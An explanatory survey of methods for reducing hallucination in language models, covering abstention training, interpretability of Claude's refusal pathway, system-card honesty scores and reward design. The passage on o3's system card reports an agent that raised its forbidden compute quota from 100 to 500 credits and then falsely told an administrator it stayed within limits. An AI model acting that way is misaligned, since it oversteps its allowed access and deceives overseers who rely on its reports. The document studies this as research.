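Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and a model from Xiaomi to give long answers in which every claim had support. They subtracted up to 0.2 from the reward for answers with little information, but the answers still became shorter. Multiplying their figures for the number of claims by the share that were correct shows what Qwen3-4B lost and gained per answer:

| Test | Right claims, before → after | Wrong claims, before → after |
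|---|---|---|
| FActScore biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| LongFact (detailed answers on many topics) | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| FACTS Grounding (answers from a supplied text) | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

On biographies, where most of the model's claims had been wrong, training removed about ten errors per answer, and the number of correct claims rose slightly. On LongFact, where about 90% of the claims were already correct, it removed two errors per answer but also six correct claims. That may make the answers worse for a reader who wants thoroughness and can tolerate an occasional mistake. Wang and colleagues had also removed the drift penalty, which may be one reason their models lost more detail than those trained with Binary RAR.

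Some of the apparent gain came from refusals. The share of Qwen3-4B's biographies without any error rose from 5% to 44%, but the model had learned to refuse about 30% of these requests, and a refusal counted as correct because it contained no claims.

Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to restore detail. They rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, but this did not noticeably increase the number of claims. When they rewarded the number of claims directly, the answers got longer, but their accuracy was the lowest of the methods compared.

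The caution models learn this way may also depend on the prompt. In another experiment, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question had no answer. When the test prompts omitted this instruction, the model recognized none of the unanswerable questions. The researchers recommend that developers include the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes every conversation.

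## Llama 3 and Claude, trained to say they do not know

Developers can also teach abstention directly, by fine-tuning a model on examples in which the response is "I don't know." They first have to find out which questions the model can't answer. Meta did this for Llama 3, its 2024 family of open-weight models, by quizzing the model on the data used to pretrain it.

### How Meta tested what Llama 3 knew

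*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cites Gekhman and colleagues for the principle that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" and not add knowledge. Meta's procedure has six steps, and Llama 3 itself does most of the work:

1. Meta takes a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Llama 3 reads the passage and writes a factual question about it.
3. Llama 3 answers the question several times from memory.
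4. Llama 3 grades each answer as right or wrong, using the passage as the reference.
5. Llama 3 also grades how informative each answer is.
6. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal, which becomes the training answer to that question.

Suppose the passage says that a small lighthouse opened in 1874. If the model is asked for the year four times and answers 1869, 1881, 1902 and 1858, every answer is specific and wrong, so the model learns to decline this question. If it replies each time that it isn't sure, its answers are uninformative and it needs no correction.

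Because the question comes from pretraining text, the model has already had a chance to learn the answer, and repeated errors suggest that it did not retain it. The same model can both answer and grade because grading is much easier when it can see the passage. Errors in the passage can still make the grades wrong, and Meta acknowledged that pretraining data contains errors and contradictions. Meta therefore added a small set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where false statements are common.

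The number of answers sampled in step 3, which Meta did not give, affects how cautious the model becomes. If the model has probability p of answering correctly each time, k independent answers are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. A fact that the model gets right 30% of the time would lead to a refusal 70% of the time with one sample, but only 6% with eight. More samples therefore preserve more half-learned facts but also leave more guesses in place.

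Meta's account of the procedure includes no measurement of how many false answers, or how many correct ones, it prevented. The procedure did not solve the problem of hallucination in long answers, as tests of Llama 3.1 by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues showed.

### R-Tuning

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler method and reports measurements. The researchers had a base model answer every question in a training set once. They put the questions where its answer matched the known one into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set. They kept the correct answer in both sets but added a follow-up question about whether the model was sure, with the reply "I am sure" in the first set and "I am unsure" in the second. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) used R-Tuning in its experiments because of the method's "broad adoption".

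The researchers fine-tuned three open models, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, for one pass over the data. They used ParaRel, which has short factual questions such as which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of, and MMLU, the multiple-choice test. They trained the models on questions from half of each dataset's subjects, then tested them on both those subjects and the remaining ones.

R-Tuning's model gives an answer and a level of confidence, so Zhang and colleagues scored it by average precision. This measure sorts the answers from most to least confident, calculates the share of answers so far that are right at each right answer, and averages those shares. A model that gets three out of four questions right scores 100% if it is least confident about the wrong answer, but only 64% (the average of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4) if it is most confident about it.

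The 13-billion-parameter model gave these results:

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning with voting | R-Tuning | R-Tuning without known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained subjects | 94.0% | 89.4% | 94.4% | 95.4% |
| ParaRel, other subjects | 64.1% | 69.1% | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| MMLU, trained subjects | 51.9% | 58.7% | 68.9% | 66.0% |
| MMLU, other subjects | 67.4% | 70.1% | 77.4% | 72.7% |

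The voting method needs no abstention training. It samples ten answers from the fine-tuned model and uses the most common answer's share as the confidence. R-Tuning did better in all four tests and needs only one answer per question when in use. Its advantage was less consistent in the smaller models. At 7 billion parameters, for example, ordinary fine-tuning scored 78.1% on ParaRel's other subjects, against 74.6% for R-Tuning.

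The last column shows a version that sorts the training questions by how much the base model's answers vary. It samples ten answers to each question and calculates their entropy:

u = −Σ p(a) · ln p(a)

where p(a) is the share of the ten that give answer a. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, an even split between two answers gives 0.69, and ten different answers give 2.30. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure". This works about as well as checking against known answers, but the cut-off is arbitrary, since the method marks half of the questions as uncertain however much the model knows.

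Zhang and colleagues concluded that declining unknown questions is a general skill, partly because training on five datasets also improved average precision on a sixth. They also tested the models on questions with no right answer, such as why mice can catch cats, or how long an invented animal called a Leogoteo lives. On three sets of such questions, the 13-billion-parameter R-Tuning model declined 96% to 98%, and the ordinary model declined 2% to 12%. A model that declined everything would score 100% on these tests, so they don't show whether the R-Tuning model was declining the right questions.

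### What abstaining costs

The usual objection to abstention training is that it adds no knowledge. It may improve a model's score by hiding what the model doesn't know, and the model may also withhold answers that it does know. A second version of R-Tuning makes it possible to measure this. In that version, the training answer to an uncertain question is just an expression such as "The answer is unknown", much like Llama 3's refusals. Zhang and colleagues reported how often the resulting model answered and how often those answers were right. Multiplying the two gives shares of all questions, here for the 13-billion-parameter model compared with ordinary fine-tuning:

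| Test | Right, ordinary → abstaining | Wrong, ordinary → abstaining | Abstained | Right answers lost per wrong answer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained subjects | 67% → 38% | 33% → 6% | 56% | 1.0 |
| ParaRel, other subjects | 42% → 23% | 58% → 7% | 70% | 0.4 |
| MMLU, trained subjects | 43% → 24% | 57% → 18% | 57% | 0.5 |
| MMLU, other subjects | 51% → 33% | 49% → 16% | 52% | 0.6 |

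The model lost between a third and a half of its right answers. The paper's accuracy figure does not show this loss because it counts only the questions the model answered. On the ParaRel subjects used in training, that figure rises from 67% to 87%, although the model gives 28 fewer right answers per 100 questions.

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, the abstaining model scores higher when c is above the figure in the last column. When c is 1, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, the abstaining model scores clearly higher on three of the tests and about the same on the other.

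This ratio was much lower for other methods, at about 0.2 in Gekhman and colleagues' "I don't know" experiment and about 0.05 for Binary RAR on PopQA. The models and questions differ, so the ratios are only roughly comparable, but abstention does not seem to require a ratio as high as R-Tuning's.

A likely cause is that R-Tuning sorts questions by a single answer from a base model that has not yet learned the format of the task. On the ParaRel subjects used in training, the 13-billion-parameter base model got 42% right, and ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 67%. The model could therefore probably have answered many of the questions R-Tuning marked as unknown after a little training. If the two fine-tuned models did equally well on the questions that the R-Tuning model answered, the ordinary model was right on about half of those it declined. Some of those right answers may have been lucky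 guesses, because fine-tuning also teaches a model which answers are common. Gekhman and colleagues used 170 answers per question, and Meta required a model to be consistently wrong before treating a fact as unknown. Both methods should misclassify fewer known facts.

The smaller models, trained mostly on refusals, learned to decline most questions. The 7-billion-parameter base model got only 27% of questions right in the MMLU subjects used for training, so roughly three-quarters of its training examples must have been refusals. After training, it answered just 10% of the questions in those subjects. Wrong answers fell from 67% to 5%, but right ones also fell, from 33% to 4%. The smallest model answered 6% and got 22% of those right, which is no better than guessing among four options, so it had not learned which questions to decline.

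Abstentions can also be false. When asked where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, one of the abstaining models replied that it was impossible to know, although he died in Paris. Several of the 16 expressions in the training data mean that nobody knows the answer, and a reader could easily believe them. "I don't know" avoids this problem because it describes only the model's own knowledge.

The main version of R-Tuning trains a model to give its best answer even when it is unsure, and to say that it is unsure. The user can then decide whether to check the answer. This works only if people notice the warning, and the model may still have to decline to answer when a mistake would be dangerous.

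### The "can't answer" pathway in Claude

These experiments measure when a model declines to answer, but they don't show what inside the model causes this. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic looked for the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024. They built an easier-to-interpret stand-in for parts of the network. It has 30 million features, internal signals that often correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas or an unfamiliar name. For a given prompt, they traced which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to the answer. They then tested the explanation by strengthening or suppressing those features in Claude itself.

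One prompt was about Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. Outside a conversation, Haiku completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball." Text that starts this way normally goes on to name a sport, so a guess is a reasonable continuation. When a user asked in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, Haiku responded that it was sorry but could find no record of such a sports figure.

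The tracing suggests that Haiku declines by default in a conversation. Features that respond to the conversation format activate a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is. Features for unfamiliar names activate that group more strongly. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the group, and Haiku replies "Basketball".

When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Underspecified".

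The same mechanism seems to explain a hallucination that the researchers did not induce. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers suppressed these known-answer features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors.

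Haiku apparently answered the question about Karpathy's papers because it recognized his name. A check based on familiarity will work for strangers and very famous people, but it is likely to fail on an obscure question about someone fairly well known. Training data like Meta's might reduce such errors, because it is built by testing the model on individual questions and can include refusals about people the model recognizes. Neither company has published a test of this.

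### What the tracing can't establish

The method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. They present the examples as proof that a mechanism exists in certain contexts, not as a general account of the model. One traced hallucination about one researcher isn't enough to estimate what share of Claude's false answers have the same cause.

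The explanation is also incomplete for the prompts they did study. The stand-in network reproduces Claude's computation imperfectly, and it copies Claude's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, without explaining them. The researchers usually had to push features far beyond their normal strength to change the answers. Activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to make Haiku decline, although the simple version of the explanation suggests it might be. The interventions in Claude itself are still good evidence that these features affect whether it answers. Ferrando and colleagues had earlier found features for known and unknown entities with a different technique, so the finding probably isn't just a product of Anthropic's method.

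Lindsey and colleagues attribute the habit of declining to fine-tuning. This is plausible, since the conversation format triggers it, but they compared only the finished model with and without that format. To show which stage of training created the pathway, they would also have needed to trace the model before and after post-training.

### Claude's honesty scores in 2026

Anthropic publishes honesty tests in the system cards that accompany its models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for two sets of difficult factual questions without web search. People at Anthropic wrote one set, called 100Q-Hard. The other, ECLeKTic, covers 12 languages and draws on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when its creators collected them. The summary gives two of the three shares for each test, and subtraction gives the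 third:

| Test | Right | Wrong | Unsure | Wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100Q-Hard | 60.1% | 27.0% | 12.9% | 68% |
| ECLeKTic | 32.7% | 12.1% | 55.2% | 18% |

Mythos Preview's low error rate on the multilingual test, 12.1%, does not show that the model is cautious in general. On 100Q-Hard, when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two-thirds of the time instead of abstaining. One possible reason for the difference is that names from a single language's Wikipedia are more often unfamiliar, which would trigger abstention if Mythos Preview has a pathway like Haiku's. Differences in the prompts or grading could also be responsible.

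Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of 100Q-Hard correctly, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6. Much of that gain probably comes from greater knowledge, and the figures don't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. The relative increase is about 47%, although the summary describes it as nearly a doubling.

Another test used questions that assume something false. Mythos Preview rejected the false assumption 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these scores are not comparable with those in earlier cards.

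The improvement was much larger when models had to notice what was missing from the conversation. In 500 prompts, the user asked for something that required a tool the model didn't have, such as running code or reading a file. Opus 4.6 avoided inventing a result in 26.0% of cases, and Mythos Preview in 84.8%. Earlier models often wrote out a made-up tool call and its output. Mythos Preview usually said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. On another 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders, it avoided inventing the content 93.8% of the time, up from a previous best of 80.8%.

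Factual knowledge matters little in these two tests, because the model only has to recognize that a tool or file is missing. Haiku 4.5 scored 61.8% on the missing-tool prompts, far above the larger Opus 4.6, so size alone doesn't explain the results. Differences in post-training are a more likely cause, although the summary does not cover what Anthropic changed.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, gives a similar overall picture. Anthropic described hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 but had a reservation about "wet blanket" responses.

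## OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which hallucinated more than their predecessor

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI (2025) reported in their system card that, on a test of facts about people, o3 gave false answers about twice as often as its earlier reasoning model, o1, and o4-mini three times as often as o1.

### More answers, both right and wrong

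The test was PersonQA, OpenAI's internal set of questions about people. The card also gives results for SimpleQA, the set of hard questions with short answers. In the table below, the shares of right and wrong answers are OpenAI's, and the last two columns follow from them:

| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Wrong ÷ questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
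| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% |

This assumes that OpenAI's figures are shares of all questions. The card describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but then each model's right and wrong answers would add up to 100%, and o1's PersonQA figures add up to only 63%.

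OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which leads to more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. The PersonQA figures fit this explanation. For every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. On AA-Omniscience's net score, o1 would lead 31 to 26. o3 would come out ahead only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about 0.7 of the credit for a right one.

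The results don't show whether o3 had learned more facts than o1. Some of its extra correct answers may be facts that o1 had also learned but didn't give, and others may be lucky guesses. The results also don't explain why o3 attempted more questions. OpenAI said that finding the cause would take more research.

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world. Comparing o4-mini with o1 therefore mixes the effect of size with any effect of training. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, doubted that the PersonQA result deserved dozens of headlines.

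### How a reward for the final answer encourages guessing

OpenAI's description of how it trained o3 does not specify the rewards. Many reasoning models, however, get a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, which can teach them to stop abstaining.

Suppose a model trained with GRPO, the algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, makes eight attempts at a question. Four are "I don't know", three are wrong guesses and one is a right guess. GRPO gives each attempt an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

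advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The average reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven attempts gets −0.38. The advantages sum to +1.5 for the four guesses and −1.5 for the four abstentions, so training favours guessing on this question even though three of the four guesses were wrong. If all eight attempts had failed, every advantage would have been zero. This reward can lower the probability of abstaining but never directly raise it.

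A model could learn this habit from math problems, where wrong guesses aren't penalized, and carry it over to questions about people. That would fit o3's results on PersonQA, though the results alone can't confirm it.

### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested how reinforcement learning on competition math problems affected abstention. Before and after this training, they gave four small open-weight models problems that were unsolvable because essential information was missing or contradictory. One problem gives the average of a run of consecutive integers after one has been erased, and asks which number was erased. The altered version leaves out that the run starts at 1, which the solver needs to know. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

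All four models declined fewer unanswerable problems after training, even though each prompt told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. None of them had declined such problems often even before training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. On these, the model got a reward of 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for any other answer. The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning with this mixture:

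| Model | Declined unanswerable word problems | Declined unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on school math (GSM8K) | Accuracy on competition math (AMC 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

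A small share of such problems can work without making the model decline everything, as a simple calculation shows. Let a be the share of unanswerable problems and p the model's chance of solving an answerable one. If the model can't tell the two kinds apart, its average reward is (1 − a) · p for answering and a for declining. With a at 0.1, declining is better only if p is below about 0.11, so on most problems the model does best by answering unless it notices that something is missing. With a at 0.5, declining is better whenever p is below 1.

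This would also explain part of the drop in accuracy. Three of the four models lost more accuracy on the hard competition problems than on school math, although the competition test has only 40 questions. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable math fell from about 55% to 45%. The smallest model learned to decline reliably only when unanswerable problems reached 30% of the training problems.

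o3-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, created the unanswerable problems by altering real ones. Shi and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that about 13% of the alterations were faulty, so some training examples may have rewarded the model being trained for declining a problem it could have solved.

The rise on factual questions is harder to interpret. Nobody can answer these questions (one asks where all aliens are located), as in some of R-Tuning's tests. All five accuracy tests cover math, so they wouldn't show whether the model declines every other kind of question.

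### False steps behind right answers

Rewarding only the final answer also leaves the reasoning unchecked. Suppose a model is asked whether the Brooklyn Bridge or the Eiffel Tower opened first. It reasons that the bridge opened in 1873 and the tower in 1889, and answers that the bridge opened first. The answer is right and earns full reward, even though the bridge opened in 1883. Training then makes both the right answer and the false date more likely.

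A check on whether an agent finished its task would also miss a false report about how it did the work, whether the report is a lie or a hallucination. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini includes an example from Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. An agent had a quota of 100 computing credits and an instruction not to change it. It raised the quota to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit and made up an explanation. This may be closer to a lie than to a hallucination, and because Apollo's tests push models strongly towards a goal, the example doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

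Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six pairs of models, each a general assistant and a reasoning model of the same size, to look for the effect of reasoning training. They tested the models on TruthfulQA, its Chinese counterpart HalluQA, and a part of HaluEval in which the model has to pick the correct answer from two candidates. The reasoning models hallucinated more on all three.

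However, only two of the six reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning themselves. The other four were distilled models, which developers had fine-tuned to imitate chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1. Their training was SFT. The paper's results also include OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which were not one of the six pairs:

| Assistant → reasoning model | TruthfulQA, truthful answers | HaluEval, correct choices | HalluQA, truthful answers |
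|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53% → 45% | 71% → 52% | 59% → 51% |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59% → 62% | 63% → 70% | 53% → 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → distilled model | 37% → 7% | 38% → 12% | 32% → 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → distilled model | 26% → 9% | 37% → 15% | 12% → 5% |

The largest drops are in the distilled models, and o1 did better than GPT-4o on every test. These results weakly support the claim that reinforcement learning itself raises hallucination.

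The HaluEval scores also look odd. Random guessing between two answers would get 50%, but the distilled models got 12% and 15%, which a lack of knowledge can't explain. Many of their responses may have been unfinished or lacked a choice that the grader could recognize, which would be failures to do the task rather than factual errors.

Li and Ng also read 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong. Most of R1's errors came from incorrect reasoning steps. This fits the idea that unchecked reasoning can cause false answers, but when a model writes out its reasoning, its mistakes will usually appear there, whatever caused them.

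### Three proposed causes

Li and Ng derive three reasons why a reward of 1 or 0 might lead to hallucination.

The first is noise. If the model has probability p of answering correctly, most attempts at a hard question earn nothing and teach nothing, and an occasional success causes a large change. The size of the random variation relative to the average learning signal is

√((1 − p) / p)

which is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.01. Training on hard questions is therefore unstable. (The paper also describes the variance itself as extremely high when p is small. By its own formula, the variance is proportional to p(1 − p), so it shrinks as p does, and only the ratio grows.)

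Another proposed cause is that training forces some randomness in the model's answers. To find a correct answer that it rarely gives, the model has to keep trying different ones, and a model that spreads its probability over many answers will produce more false ones. But the proof assumes that training keeps a minimum probability on every untried answer. A reward for being right pushes a model towards giving its most probable answer every time, as the GPT-4 example of two possible answers showed, so how much randomness remains depends on how developers set up the training.

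The last cause is a false local optimum, a state in which the model is wrong but small changes bring no improvement. A model that always gives the same wrong answer gets zero reward on every attempt, so it has nothing to learn from. The problem remains even if the model isn't quite certain. If it has a 0.1% chance of giving the right answer and makes eight attempts, all eight fail about 99.2% of the time.

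These arguments explain well why reinforcement learning may leave errors in place. They explain less well why a reasoning model would make errors that its predecessor didn't, since a model stuck on a wrong answer usually preferred that answer before training. The argument about guessing explains new errors more directly, but Li and Ng's analysis doesn't cover abstention.

### Rewarding each step

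Li and Ng's remedy, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), checks every sentence of the chain of thought. A separate model compares the sentence with passages from Wikipedia and gives it 1 if they support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The total reward is

1 for a right final answer, or 0 for a wrong one + the average score of the sentences

A right answer with two supported sentences, one neutral one and one contradicted one gets 1 + 1/4 = 1.25.

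FSPO changes how this reward affects individual sentences. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a false sentence in a successful answer becomes more likely. FSPO reverses the sign for that sentence. If the whole answer has an advantage of 0.8, the contradicted sentence gets −0.8. Likewise, a supported sentence in an unsuccessful answer gets a positive advantage. In the example of the two landmarks, the model would still learn to say that the bridge opened first, but the false date would become less likely. The method also lets the model learn when every final answer is wrong.

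The researchers trained a Qwen2.5-7B base model on 2,000 factual questions with supporting passages and about 8,000 math problems. Its score rose from 48% to 83% on HaluEval and from 38% to 58% on TruthfulQA. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of hard math problems, rose from 36% to 76%. Any reinforcement learning on the same data would have produced some of this gain, so the comparison with ordinary GRPO is more informative. FSPO did better than GRPO on both HaluEval and MATH-500 throughout training. Its responses were about as long as GRPO's, so the model had not raised its score by writing less. Increasing the number of factual questions to 4,000 or 8,000 did not improve the HaluEval score further.

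*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) also rewards factual reasoning. It splits the chain of thought into atomic facts, much as FActScore does with biographies, and checks each against reference knowledge. Training also teaches the model to say "I don't know" when it lacks information. In distilled reasoning models, the method reduced the rate of incorrect answers on SimpleQA by 20.3% and preserved strong performance on difficult science and math tests. Some of that reduction may come from the models declining to answer.

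The independent study *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that invented facts in a chain of thought made the final answer less likely to be right. Favouring chains whose stated facts were all true considerably improved accuracy.

### Evidence that reasoning training improves recall

Reasoning can also help a model retrieve what it knows. *Thinking to Recall* sampled many answers to each question and counted how often at least one was right. Reasoning consistently raised this figure, mostly by improving recall rather than by breaking complex questions into parts. The paper identified two reasons. Writing extra tokens gives the model more computation before it answers, and recalling related facts makes the right one easier to recall. For example, listing a film's cast might help the model remember its director.

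Reinforcement learning seems to help models recall facts stored in their weights. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, found that reasoning models recalled more facts than their instruction-tuned counterparts. A prompt that guided the instruction-tuned models step by step through a hierarchy of knowledge closed most of the gap in five model families. These models therefore had much of the missing knowledge in their weights but didn't find it when asked directly.

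In a controlled experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model on facts it couldn't produce, and it got better at recalling other facts that were common in text but that it previously couldn't recall. SFT had the opposite effect on the model Kaplan and colleagues studied, whose accuracy on facts it already knew fell by about 15 points when it learned unknown ones. The difference makes sense because SFT forces the model to reproduce an answer it is given, while reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the model already produces.

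*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) trained models from three families to give short factual answers without a chain of thought, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Accuracy rose by about 27% on average across three tests, and by more than 53% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. These are relative gains, so a 27% rise would take a model from 40% to about 51%. The researchers attribute the improvement to easier access to facts the models already held. Rewarding only the final answer evidently doesn't always reduce factual accuracy.

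### What separates the two sets of results

The studies disagree partly because the work on recall counts right answers, while Shi and colleagues counted refusals. A model can improve on the first measure and get worse on the second, as o3 did on PersonQA.

Recall also depends on what the training covers. In *Beyond Reasoning*, reinforcement learning improved recall when it rewarded factual answers. Training on math and code gives the model less practice at searching its memory. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models did 6.9% worse on factual questions when forced to skip their reasoning, but that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised their recall by a further 0.8%. The gain is small, but the researchers took it as a sign that training on math and code had not fully developed the models' reasoning about facts.

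Models that only imitate reasoning do worse than those that learn it through their own attempts. According to Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, distilled models often copy the appearance of self-correction without learning to explore what they know. This fits the large drops in Li and Ng's distilled models. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* also found better calibration in models trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning than in models trained with only one.

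The best-supported condition is whether a model can earn a reward for abstaining. After Shi and colleagues changed only a tenth of the training problems, three of their four models went from almost never declining unanswerable questions to declining most of them. Binary RAR, which also rewards "I don't know", had a similar effect on short factual questions. The evidence on subject matter and imitation is weaker because it comes largely from comparing models that also differ in other ways. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, is also a reasoning model but hallucinated less than o3, so reasoning training does not inevitably raise error rates.

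## TruthRL and other rewards that make a wrong answer cost more than none

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else gives a model no reason to abstain. In September 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by three OpenAI researchers and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, argued that most tests of language models score answers this way and that this helps hallucination persist through post-training. The paper proposed scoring a wrong answer lower than an abstention. Other researchers have tried similar rewards in training.

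### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from examples and apply it to new sentences, but it can't work out the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, from other people's birthdays. When asked for his birthday three times, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates, even though it was prompted to answer only if it knew.

Suppose the pretraining text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. The share of statements that appear only once, here 20%, is roughly the chance that the next statement will be about someone new, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If questions follow the same distribution as the text, about 20% of them will be about birthdays the model has never seen. A random guess at one of these will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

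For facts of this kind, then, a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The full bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is that share, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the two middle terms come to 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the error rate is at least 18%. With only a million examples the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%. The paper also shows that a calibrated model can get close to s, so facts that appear more than once need not cause errors in this idealized setting.

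Because of the last term, δ, the bound doesn't mean that assistants must hallucinate. A model that replied "I don't know" to every question would make no errors, but its δ would be large because the training text usually gives the date. Pretraining keeps δ small, but post-training can raise it, so GPT-4's loss of calibration could be read as a trade-off for hallucinating less. OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls it a misconception that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain.

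The bound assumes that the training text contains no errors. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) stress that pretraining pushes models towards hallucination even then. They also argue that removing errors from the pretraining text and adding abstentions would not solve most of the problem. A calibrated base model would abstain about as often as abstentions appear in the text, and would otherwise still state dates.

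The theory's notion of a fact has changed since its first version in 2024. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework had no standard of truth apart from the training text. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper instead divides possible texts into valid ones and errors.

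The paper also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. In each of ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", though the word was in the prompt. The paper attributes this to a poor model for the task, partly because language models process tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled out the word and counted one D.

### Tests that reward a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it has no basis for an answer, but the model would then do worse on most tests, where even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than an abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, on which an abstention may score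 below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. The paper concludes that more hallucination tests won't help much while the main tests penalize caution. On SimpleQA, for example, o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it makes far more errors.

Benchmark scores affect a model's behaviour only indirectly, through developers who use them to choose training data, methods and finished models. This link is plausible, but the paper argues for it without measuring its strength. The evidence about training rewards is more direct. When Shi and colleagues rewarded abstention on a tenth of their training problems, most of their models began to decline unanswerable questions.

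### How large should the penalty be?

Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. An answer with probability p of being right scores on average

p − (1 − p) · L

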